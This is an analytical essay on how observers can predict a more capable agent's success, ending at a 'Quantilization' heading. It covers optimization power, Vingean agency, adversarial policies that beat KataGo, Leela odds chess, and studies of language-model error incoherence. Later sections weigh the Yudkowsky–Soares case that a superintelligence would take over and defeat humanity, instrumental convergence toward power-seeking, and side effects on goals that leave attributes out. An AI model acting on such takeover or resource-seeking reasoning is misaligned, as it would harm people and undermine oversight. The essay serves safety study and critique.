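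RandomBlue may also be weak because it can start one plan and switch to another on the next turn. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in a network trained to judge each position without remembering the earlier moves. In overwhelmingly good positions, where several moves looked certain to win, the network sometimes switched between ways of winning and ended up with a draw or even a loss. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. With that help, their largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people. Lack of memory therefore seems to be a fairly small handicap, and RandomBlue's main problem is probably its bad moves.

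### Lack of computing time or lack of information

The rules of probability seem to imply that you should give Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same chance of winning. If you have odds for the first move, for the second move given the first, and so on, you can multiply them to get the probability of any complete game. Adding up the probabilities of the games that Deep Blue wins gives its chance of winning. Your odds for RandomBlue are the same at every step, so the total should be the same.

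Yudkowsky explains that people aren't logically omniscient, meaning they don't know every consequence of what they believe. An amateur can give odds on the moves in any single position, but there are far too many possible games for anyone to combine those odds into a forecast of the result. The amateur believes Deep Blue will win because of other evidence, such as its record against Kasparov. Strictly speaking, the odds for the moves and the odds for the result contradict each other, but finding the contradiction would take an impossible amount of calculation.

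A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested treating the problem as what economists call asymmetric information, in which one side of a deal knows something the other doesn't. If an oil company drills test wells and then offers to buy a field you thought was worthless, the offer is evidence that the field is worth more than you thought, even if you never see the test results. You can read Deep Blue's surprising move the same way, as a choice based on information you don't have.

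In the two-move example, the arithmetic is the same whether the expert worked out that z was brilliant or learned it by peeking at a hidden card. The two explanations differ if the observer has unlimited time to think, which would let the observer match the expert's reasoning but not see the hidden card.

Suppose first that z is brilliant only when a face-down card is an ace. Thinking longer won't reveal the card, so the observer will keep giving z a 5% chance and expecting the expert to win 61.5% of the time and RandomBlue 58.5%. These forecasts are consistent because the result depends on the card as well as on the moves.

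Chess has no hidden cards, and the moves alone determine the result. An observer with unlimited time could work out whether z was brilliant, and would then be certain whether the expert would play it. A new RandomBlue built from these improved probabilities would play z exactly when the expert did, and the two forecasts would agree.

An observer with unlimited time might still be unsure of Deep Blue's next move, because several moves might be equally good or the program might have quirks that the observer didn't know about. But the observer could work out the odds of the result from the odds of the moves.

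For chess, Yudkowsky's explanation is correct, and the commenter's is a useful approximation. An amateur can't follow Deep Blue's calculations, and may as well treat them as hidden information available only to Deep Blue.

The water board probably faces both problems. Its system may have sensor readings that the members haven't seen, and it has done calculations that they couldn't do. The members can ask for the readings, but the readings won't make the calculations any easier.

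### Measuring optimization in bits

Knowing that a driver is trying to reach the airport tells a passenger something that odds for each turn leave out. Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how much an agent achieves in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). First, rank all the possible outcomes by how well they serve the agent's goal. Then find the share of them that are at least as good as the outcome the agent got. The agent's optimization power, in bits, is

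−log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good).

Suppose the drive to the airport has ten junctions, and the driver can go left or right at each. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible routes. If only one of them reaches the airport in time, taking it is a 1-in-1,024 outcome, or 10 bits. If four routes do, success is a 1-in-256 outcome, or 8 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of routes that arrive in time.

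Some outcomes may be much more likely than others, so it isn't always sensible to count them all equally. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Ten bits then means an outcome at least as good had a 1-in-1,024 chance under the default distribution.

Yudkowsky argued that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence that something was optimizing for them. One commenter pointed out that this depends on what the optimizer would have done. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits of optimization. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence that no optimizer produced it, even though an outcome that good would be rare by chance. Similarly, if a masked chess player barely beats a beginner, that is evidence that the player isn't Kasparov,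 even though most random players would have lost.

Optimization power also does not account for how hard the agent had to work. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as far more optimization, though both are equally easy to press. The measure therefore describes how good a result is compared with some baseline, and it indicates skill only if the baseline accounts for how easy the task was.

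The AI researcher Abram Demski has a more basic objection to the baseline. The figure of 10 bits comes from comparing the trip with one in which the driver turns at random, but the passenger doesn't believe the driver is doing that. If we sampled whole trips from the passenger's actual beliefs, the turns would vary unpredictably from one trip to the next, but the car would still reach the airport nearly every time. Measured against those beliefs, an arrival that the passenger thought 99% likely would count as only about 0.01 bits.

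To get the larger number, the passenger must forget that the driver is trying to reach the airport but remember everything else about the car and the city. This is easy to imagine here, but Demski doubts there is a general rule for it. We would need to know which part of the world is the agent before we could remove it. He concludes that the measure is better for checking agents we have already found than for finding new ones.

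One reader replied that people do this all the time, as when they judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done in the friend's place. Demski agreed that this often works, but doubted that it could be turned into satisfactory mathematics. His alternative uses endorsement, which roughly means that the observer would adopt the agent's choice on learning what it was.

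The baseline driver works like RandomBlue, choosing each turn at random with the probabilities the passenger assigns. Demski's objection shows that we have to construct this driver separately, because the passenger's beliefs about the trip already include the expectation of arriving.

### Vingean agency

In 2022 Demski used the term "Vingean agency" for the way an agent looks to an observer who knows less than it does. In his example, Bob believes Alice knows everything Bob knows, and possibly more. So Bob expects whatever Alice does to work at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He can't predict her actions in detail, so he does best by asking which outcomes would be good or bad for her.

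If Bob knows that Alice wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese to the left. He doesn't need to model her beliefs separately, because he doesn't think she is wrong about anything. He treats her choice as information about the world, much as the amateur treats the expert's choice of z.

Demski observes that this kind of agency disappears when Bob becomes the smarter one. If he understands the situation better than Alice does, he can predict her actions from what he knows about her, including her mistakes. This can happen without any change in Alice. Between the two extremes are cases in which each knows things the other doesn't.

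Demski says that ants have very little Vingean agency for him because he already understands how they find the food in his house. But he can still ignore the details and assume that they will find it, which saves effort and is accurate enough for most purposes.

*Relative Abstracted Agency*, a post by Audere, suggests placing an agent on this scale by comparing how valuable it would be to have a yes-or-no question answered about its goals or about its physical state. The more valuable the answer about goals is by comparison, the more it makes sense to treat the thing as an agent. You would rather know a rock's physical state, but you would probably rather know a superintelligence's goals. An observer with infinite computing power could simulate everything in detail and wouldn't need to think about goals.

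Vingean agency seems too narrow to define agency in general. A critic of Demski's objected that children are clearly agents, even though an adult may do everything more competently than they do. Demski replied that children still surprise him often enough in pursuit of their own goals, and that we can also look at them from the point of view of a less capable observer. That saves the definition, but only by letting us choose the observer. Vingean agency makes more sense as a relationship between an agent and an observer. For example, Kasparov has it relative to an amateur but may not have it relative to Stockfish.

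### Thermostats and pinball machines

RandomBlue also helps answer the objections that readers of *Belief in Intelligence* raised about pinball machines and thermostats. We can predict their results without predicting their steps, although neither seems intelligent. To test whether either is like Kasparov, we can replace it with a random version built from our own forecasts of its steps and ask whether we would still predict the same result.

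For a pinball machine, the odds at each junction are enough to tell us that the ball will reach the bottom. Its arrival also gives us practically zero bits of information, since almost every path leads there. One reader of the post added that water never climbs a small rise to reach a bigger drop beyond it. A chess player, by contrast, may sacrifice a queen for a larger gain later.

An opponent who plays random legal moves is like the pinball machine. Its moves are hard to predict, but we can work out from the odds of its moves alone that it will lose. So a case like Kasparov's requires more than being unsure of the actions and sure of the result.

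The thermostat example is different, because the owner's forecasts of the switching leave out what the owner expects about the temperature. Suppose the owner is at work and, knowing only the time and the season, thinks that the heating is on 40% of the time. A heater that switched on at random with those odds would let the house get cold on an unusually cold day and overheat it if the family had a dozen guests. The owner expects the thermostat to keep the room at 20°C in both cases. The commenter who raised this example was therefore right that the gap between forecasting the switching and forecasting the temperature doesn't require intelligence.

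However, this gap exists only because the owner lacks the temperature readings, so the thermostat is like the expert who peeks at a hidden card. A random heater built from forecasts that used those readings would work just like the thermostat. The chess amateur's gap has a different cause, since no extra information about the position would close it.

This makes the thermostat's status depend on who is looking at it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same is true of agency in general. In this view, whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on choices such as where we draw its boundary and which goals we regard as meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the "goal" of giving that output. The paper's argument is philosophical, and it leaves open how an observer should make these choices. It mentions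 one possibility, based on Dennett's work, of picking the description that predicts or explains best.

Yudkowsky uses a similar test. He thinks it is worth describing something as pursuing a goal when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps, and no simpler description would do as well. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say that, without giving it a goal. For the owner at work, the best description of the thermostat is "it keeps the room at 20°C". An engineer watching the thermometer doesn't need that description, but an amateur watching Kasparov has nothing better to go on than knowing that he is very good and wants to win.

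## When a smarter agent can be counted on to succeed

An amateur who predicts that Kasparov will win assumes that Kasparov wants to win, is skilled enough to do it, will keep trying throughout the game, and has enough pieces. Even a world champion can't win if he starts with only a king. These assumptions are safe in an ordinary game, but in other settings any one of them can be false while the others are true. Experiments with game programs and language models have tested the assumptions about skill, resources and consistency, and found that each holds only within limits.

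### Instrumental efficiency

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* makes the belief about skill precise. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you, within some domain, if its strategy always serves its goal at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. The strategy may still be imperfect, as long as you can't find a better one.

This lets you rule out some choices without predicting any. Suppose a friend says that an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible would follow plan X, and you notice that plan Y would make more. You can be fairly sure that the AI won't follow X, unless X is better than you think or Y is worse. But you can't conclude that it will follow Y, because it may know of an even better plan.

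The closest familiar example is the stock market. Nobody can reliably predict that a large company's share price will rise 10% in the next month, because traders who saw the rise coming would buy now and push the price up at once. The price can be badly wrong, but you can't tell in advance in which direction. Arbital calls the same property in an agent's beliefs epistemic efficiency. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't expect to know that its estimate is 10% too high.

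The comparison fails because markets set prices and don't choose strategies. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market and get back a reactor design that no engineer could improve. Companies do choose strategies, but often badly. Arbital notes that a company's share price commonly jumps when it fires its chief executive, after years in which many investors knew the appointment was a mistake but had no way to profit from correcting it.

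Unlike most agents, markets also have a way of removing their errors. A trader who spots a wrong price earns money by correcting it. If you spot a chess program's mistake, you can win games by exploiting it, but the program will keep making it until somebody retrains the program.

According to Arbital, an ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient, although a grandmaster with hours to think might sometimes find a better move. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares such a program to a machine that outputs whichever move leads to a win, but warns that the comparison exaggerates what the program can do. Few everyday systems come close to instrumental efficiency. One reader of Arbital's entry on efficiency guessed that when a Google Maps route seems stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it really is.

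Even if an agent is truly efficient, you can only conclude that its chance of success is at least as high as that of your own best plan. If a local engineer's best repair plan has a 70% chance of halving the water board's leakage, the engineer should give an efficient planner at least a 70% chance. If the engineer's best plan has a 5% chance, the planner's efficiency alone is no reason for confidence. To be nearly certain of success, the engineer must also believe that the planner is much better than any local engineer and that the task leaves room for the extra skill to matter.

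### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how far a strong record can be trusted. They attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. The researchers instead trained an "adversary" against a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its defeats. The adversary could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but on the board it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

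Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. The new adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7%, when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans by the researchers' estimate. At ten million steps per move, which takes more than an hour a move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

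The adversary learned to beat KataGo, but it is a terrible Go player that even amateurs beat. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and used the same strategy to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that practically guarantees a human professional a win.

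KataGo was therefore not instrumentally efficient in these positions, even relative to amateurs, who could see that the ring was in danger. For most of a typical lost game, it also estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

KataGo's error undermines one Arbital reader's argument for expecting efficiency everywhere. The reader reasoned that if people could predict an error in a superintelligence's estimates, the superintelligence could predict it too and would correct it. This assumes that an agent good enough at a task is also good at noticing its own errors, but KataGo, though superhuman at Go, was much worse than a beginner at noticing its error.

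KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 steps per move. But after more training against the improved versions, the adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to fix the weakness. They tested a later version of KataGo with more training on ring positions, ran nine rounds of alternating attack and defense, and built a new Go program around a different type of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each of these three defenses. The table shows the results when the defender used 65,536 search steps per move.

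| Defense | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-picked ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

All three adversaries still won by capturing rings, with variations that human players found no harder to handle. The defenses did make attacks require more computing power. Against the program that had gone through nine rounds, an adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games at 512 steps, but only 4% at 4,096. The program with the new network was also weaker than KataGo to begin with, so its 78% isn't a fair comparison.

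Players who don't know the trick should still expect to lose to KataGo. Its record was good evidence of how it would do against opponents who try to play well, but not against opponents who had spent months looking for a weakness. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the ring before, though KataGo had been public since 2019. A prediction that a smarter agent will succeed should therefore take into account whether anyone is searching for its mistakes. In the water board example, a dishonest contractor might look for loopholes in the plan, which is a risk that leaking pipes don't pose.

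### How much material outweighs skill

In chess at odds, the stronger player starts with a piece missing, which tests how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. Volunteers have built versions of the program Leela Chess Zero for these games. *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) describes a match in which one version started each game without a knight and beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. Each side had 15 minutes a game, plus 10 seconds a move.

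A rook is a bigger handicap, but Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of 31 games without one, drew eight and lost five. For decades, chess players had assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game. Leela's opponents had an average rating of 2166 and were competing for prize money. They had 90 minutes a game, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed in up to twelve games at once. Players had to be almost perfect to win. Everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy score of at least 97%, and some players scored above 90% and lost.

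In 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore the chess engine Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen in exchange for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and international masters, the next title down, played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14, after a losing score on his first day.

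The next table gives the approximate rating at which a person would score 50% against these bots.

| Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 2600 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 2400 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 2900 |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 2600 |
| Queen | Blitz | Close to 2400 |

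These are the project's own estimates, and some rest on little data. For example, Leela played only two games without a knight in Jerusalem, and won both. The figure for rook odds in blitz is firmer because it comes from 59 games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, only a few of whom won.

The amount of material needed to offset the gap in skill depends heavily on the human's thinking time. In slow games, the rating a human needs to break even with Leela is about 200 points higher when Leela starts without a knight instead of a rook. Cutting the human's time from 90 minutes to three raises that rating by about 500 points. In slow games, a rook makes up for very roughly 1,100 rating points, if a top engine is rated 3500. Without the handicap, a player rated 2400 would expect to score about one point in 560 games against such an engine. The comparison is loose, because engines and people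 have separate rating lists and Leela was playing fast.

If Leela started a rook down, a perfect opponent would beat it every time. Leela wins these games against humans by keeping the position complicated until the human makes a mistake, so its success depends on the other player as well as its own skill. An agent in a lost position can still lose even if it chooses better moves than any observer could suggest.

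When giving odds, Leela also makes mistakes that spectators can identify. Its search assumes an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early draw against a weaker player it would probably have beaten. As with KataGo, people can also practice against a program that doesn't change. Uri Blass, who organized the Jerusalem event, complained on a chess forum that the version without a queen was too easy to prepare for. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* he describes playing the first seven moves of a game from memory.

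### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

The expectation that an agent will succeed also assumes that it keeps working toward the same result. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined this in language models by asking whether their mistakes are consistent. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

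Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose the correct answer to a question is A. A model that answers B all 30 times has an error-incoherence of 0, because its mistake never changes. If its wrong answers are scattered over B, C and D, more of its error comes from variance and the figure is closer to 1.

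The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. On every task, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were clearly less consistent than those with less, although about equally accurate. But giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the inconsistency. A model may reason for unusually long on a particular attempt because it is already having trouble.

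In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

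Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, of which 40% is variance, and a large model has a total error of 0.10, of which 60% is variance. The large model is more "incoherent", even though its variance is 0.06, compared with 0.16 for the small model. You need the total error to predict whether an agent will succeed, but the split between bias and variance helps you predict what a failure would look like. Hägele and colleagues expect failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

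That conclusion goes further than the measurements. A consistent mistake can come from a blind spot as well as from a wrong goal. KataGo loses its rings very consistently, and nobody attributes this to a wrong goal. The tasks also had clear targets, and the researchers believe there was no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, it would account for a growing share of the error as models improve.

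Inconsistent steps can still produce a consistent result. The friend driving to the airport can miss a turn and take the next one, and the arrival is predictable because the driver notices mistakes and corrects them. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers divided the variance by about the number of answers averaged. They point out that this rarely works for actions in the world, which usually can't be undone. The water board could ask for several plans before any digging starts and see whether they agree, although a planner that consistently overlooks something would make the same mistake in all of them.

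### The chess argument about superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented to a wide audience the idea that a smarter agent's success can be predicted. They argue that a superintelligent AI would take over the world and kill everyone. They consider it easy to predict that a chess engine will beat a human, even though nobody can foresee the engine's moves, and they think the same is true of a conflict between a superintelligence and people, which is the subject of the chapter "We'd Lose".

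The chess comparison is meant to show that a superintelligence would win if its goals conflicted with human survival. It doesn't show that they would conflict, because the rules of chess already set the two players against each other. That part of the argument needs separate support.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that a smarter AI would win. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, counts whether a misaligned AI would succeed as one of the open questions. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book, gives several reasons why chess is a poor model. Chess players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Generals and biologists have incomplete information and learn by trying things, which takes time however clever they are.

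The review also observes that chess players start with equal resources, while a rogue AI would start with far less than governments and large companies. It argues that intelligence alone didn't give the Manhattan Project's scientists political power. They needed the state's resources to build the bomb, and Roosevelt and Truman stayed in charge.

Odds chess shows that a stronger player can win despite starting with much less material, even against masters, but that an opponent with enough extra material and time to think will beat it. Nobody has measured anything similar for wars or economies, so we can't say whether a rogue AI's initial disadvantage in resources would be small enough to overcome. The review overstates how often ordinary chess is decided by a small difference in intelligence, since a 100-point rating advantage gives an expected score of only about 64%. It is easy to predict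 that an engine will beat an amateur because the gap between them is enormous.

Yudkowsky had answered the objection about resources before the book came out. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* argues that a sufficiently superhuman agent could win a conflict despite a great material disadvantage, much as a superhuman Go player might beat the human champion after giving away two stones. Its other, far more extreme examples include an AI that takes over the stock market in a month starting with $1,000, and one that defeats the world's armed forces with a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. The Go example is realistic, but it offers little support for the others, which involve much larger handicaps in domains where no one has measured superhuman skill.

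The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the world's complexity. The reviewer thinks some systems, such as living things and elections, are too complex for anyone to control precisely. On Arbital's account, a complicated domain is more likely to contain rules that a smarter agent could use and people don't know, so people can't set a low limit on how well the agent might do. That seems right, but being unable to rule out success is different from expecting it, and not knowing the rules should make us less sure of both success and failure.

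A reader of the review made a better reply to the point about complexity, arguing in a comment on Understanding AI that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. Nobody can predict the plasma in a fusion reactor for long, for example, but fast control systems hold it in place by correcting small deviations as they occur. An agent could therefore succeed in a chaotic domain without forecasting it, if it got quick feedback and had the means to act. Fast control helps less with a task like winning an election, where much of the feedback arrives on one day.

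Another objection is that people needn't play alone. The reviewer notes that anyone facing a chess program can consult a copy of it, as chess cheats do, and have roughly even chances. An earlier essay on the blog Windows on Theory similarly argued that people in a real conflict would use all the tools they had. The reviewer therefore thinks the important question is whether the best AI would be much smarter than people advised by the second-best. That is a fair restatement, but the advice only helps if the second AI is nearly as strong and is trying to help. Unlike a chess engine's goal, the adviser's might be in doubt.

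The online *Resources for Chapter 6* leaves these disputes open. It refers readers to the book for how an AI could win a fight or threaten people from inside a computer, and calls countering or keeping up with a superintelligence "a dicey affair."

### From one domain to another

Even within chess, strength in ordinary games doesn't guarantee good judgment in every position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through. People see at once that it is a draw, but Stockfish misjudges it, despite a rating more than 800 points above the human record. Stockfish would still beat every human, because such positions are rare and a player would have to reach one first.

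Skill does sometimes carry over from one task to another. The Leela version that gave up a queen for a knight used a network meant for games without a rook, and still beat nearly everyone. But the two tasks are very similar, with the same rules, the same pieces and the same need to set problems for an opponent who is ahead.

A goal may carry over to new situations less well than skill does. *Chess bots do not have goals*, another LessWrong post, argues that many different goals would look like "trying to win" as long as a program can only make legal chess moves, but few of them would look that way in the outside world. Someone replied that the worry is about general AI, which won't have trained in a narrow domain. That answers the point about chess programs, but we can't infer from an agent's broad training which goal it will follow in a new situation. Chess results are evidence that a skilled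 agent with a known goal will usually achieve it, but we can't use them to work out another agent's goal.

The water board should therefore give little weight to how well its system writes software or plays games. A record of halving leakage in other towns is much better evidence, especially if those towns had old pipes and a similar budget. The members could also ask whether the system has failed anywhere and whether the failures had something in common, since a system can succeed a hundred times in ordinary cases and still have a blind spot like KataGo's. Suppose they are 90% sure of each of four things: that the system is trying to reduce leakage, that it will stay on course, that its plan is better than any they could find, and that the budget is large enough. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all four are right is about 66%.

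## Side effects that the planner's goal does not mention

The airport passenger can predict the arrival, but can't infer from this whether the friend will speed. The passenger may feel sure that the friend won't race past a school at eighty miles an hour, but that is because the friend knows the law, doesn't want to hurt anyone, and understands that "get me to the airport" doesn't mean "by any means".

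Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare instructions to an AI system with contracts between people. A contract rarely covers every situation, and people fill its gaps by drawing on a structure outside it. They suggest that researchers should try to build AI systems that can do the same. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that an AI system has only the values people program into it, and that these can still conflict with what its users want because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. "Program" seems the wrong word for systems that learn from human writing, since they may pick up many unstated norms along the way. But the water board couldn't infer from the goal of halving the leakage that its planner had done so, and would need separate evidence.

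### Three classes of consequence

Suppose the board is right about its planner's goal and skill. Some consequences of the plan are then *fixed by the goal*, such as the fall in leakage. Others are *useful for almost any goal*, such as an accurate map of the pipes or money in reserve. *The rest* include the water pressure at the hospital, the noise of the digging, and the number of jobs for local plumbers. A side effect is any consequence that the goal neither requires nor rules out, so it can come from the second or third group.

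Very different goals tend to lead to the same intermediate steps, which researchers call *instrumental convergence*. This is why people could learn something from Arbital's alien machine without knowing what it was for. Besides the superconducting cables, they might find metal pipes and guess that the builders chose a hard material so the pipes would keep their shape. An observer can therefore be surer of an agent's methods than of its goal. Energy, money, information and freedom from interference help with most large tasks, so a capable planner will probably try to get some of them if nothing stops it.

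*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes such tendencies mathematically, in terms of what most goals would favor. There can be exceptions, since a planner with a small task may have no use for extra resources. For example, the friend wants enough fuel to reach the airport but has no reason to buy more.

Instrumental convergence gives us some reason to expect side effects on things that a planner's goal doesn't mention. If a planner gathers resources for its goal, some of them will come from those things, because whatever it acquires was usually being used for something else. For example, a repair crew that spends the month digging up mains can't also service the hospital's pumps.

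### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a mathematical model of a person who can change the world only through a robot. It has four parts:

- The world has L attributes, which are numbers measuring the things the person cares about. The person always prefers more of each.
- A shared constraint limits which combinations are possible. Raising any attribute uses up some of what is available.
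- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's goal mentions only some of the attributes, fewer than L, and always rewards more of each one it mentions.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle to a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible value.

Suppose, for example, that the town can divide 100 days of repair work each month between leaks and the hospital's supply. Each kind of work has diminishing returns, so we measure its benefit by the square root of the days spent on it. The planner's goal is to maximize the benefit of work on leaks.

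| Days on leaks | Days on the hospital's supply | Total benefit to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the starting point) | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

As long as the hospital gets even one day, the planner can serve its goal better by moving that day to the leaks, so it hasn't finished until the hospital gets nothing. It would do the same, without hostility, to anything else that used the crew's time. The town gains at first, so early results could mislead the board. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a simulated content-recommendation system with four attributes, including advertising revenue and community well-being. Whichever two the goal mentioned, optimizing them eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

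The first theorem doesn't show that the outcome is bad. If the hospital's supply mattered only a tenth as much, the town's total would rise from 5.4 to 10, and the board should be pleased.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which things must go badly. Pick any level of well-being, however low. Any incomplete goal will eventually push the person down to that level or below it, provided that two conditions hold:

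1. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the set of possible states that are at least as good as any given level is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition usually holds when each extra unit of an attribute matters less than the one before. The second determines how bad the result can get. Suppose we score each service by the logarithm of its days, so that losing nearly all of a service is a disaster. The starting point then scores 7.4. If a rule guarantees the hospital one day a month, the final score is 4.6. If the rule guarantees only a hundredth of a day, the score is 0, and it falls by another 4.6 for every further hundredfold cut in the guarantee.

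Several of the model's assumptions may not fit the water board. The theorems concern goals for which more is always better, but the board's planner is supposed to halve the leakage, and once it has done so it has no obvious reason to take more of the crew's time. However, a planner that tries to be as certain as possible of halving the leakage might still use every spare day to improve its chances. The model also assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources, but some side effects are good for the same reason the plan is. For example, fewer leaks should mean fewer flooded basements, even if the goal doesn't mention basements.

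Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that progress on the goal is real progress for the person. This is hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown. The other is to let the person stop the robot or change its goal at regular intervals. This can guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, the world doesn't change faster than the person can react, and the goal always mentions the attributes that currently matter most. In the example, a board that checked the split every month could stop at 50 days each, but only if it thought to check the hospital.

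### Do unforeseen effects cancel out?

People's plans also have effects that nobody foresees. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The help changes the timing of both people's journeys home, and they delay others by a few seconds along the way. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and even a slight delay changes which child it is. Everything the child goes on to do is then partly a result of the help. These later effects are probably much larger than the benefit to the old lady.

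Greaves argues that the good and bad effects almost certainly won't cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 8 units from zero after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000.

These effects can still cancel in expectation. You have no more reason to think that helping will lead to the better child than to think that walking on will. Greaves argues that you should give both possibilities the same probability, so they make no difference to the comparison between helping and not helping. This relies on a principle of indifference, which has well-known problems. If you know nothing about the color of a book, you could give it a one-half chance of being red because it is either red or not, or a much smaller chance because there are many colors.

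Greaves thinks the principle is safe enough for cases like the old lady's. She accepts that it doesn't apply to "complex" cases, where real reasons conflict and there is no clear way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

Even if Greaves is right, the water board can't treat the effect on the hospital in this way. Her argument applies only if the board has no more reason to expect harm than benefit. If the hospital's supply and the leak repairs compete for the same crew, the board has a reason to expect harm. That harm also fits Greaves's definition of a foreseeable effect. When comparing expected values, she counts an effect as foreseeable if our choice changes its probability in a definite direction, even when it is very unlikely either way.

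The harder a planner searches, the more these side effects matter. Suppose each possible plan's score is the sum of two independent parts, one for the plan's cleverness and one for how much it takes from things the goal doesn't mention. Both parts follow the same bell curve with an average of zero, so some plans give to those things instead of taking from them.

On average, a plan chosen at random takes nothing, the best-scoring of ten takes about 1.1 standard deviations, and the best of 1,000 takes about 2.3. An effect unrelated to the score, such as which children are born, averages zero however many plans the planner compares.

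So it may be reasonable to ignore a plan's very long-run effects, but not its effects on things that compete with its goal. Human plans have this problem too, as when a factory cuts costs by polluting the river downstream. But people usually compare fewer plans, and they reject many of them because of concerns that nobody wrote down. With a much stronger planner, the board can expect the plan to harm something outside the goal, but it won't know what.

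### Quantilization

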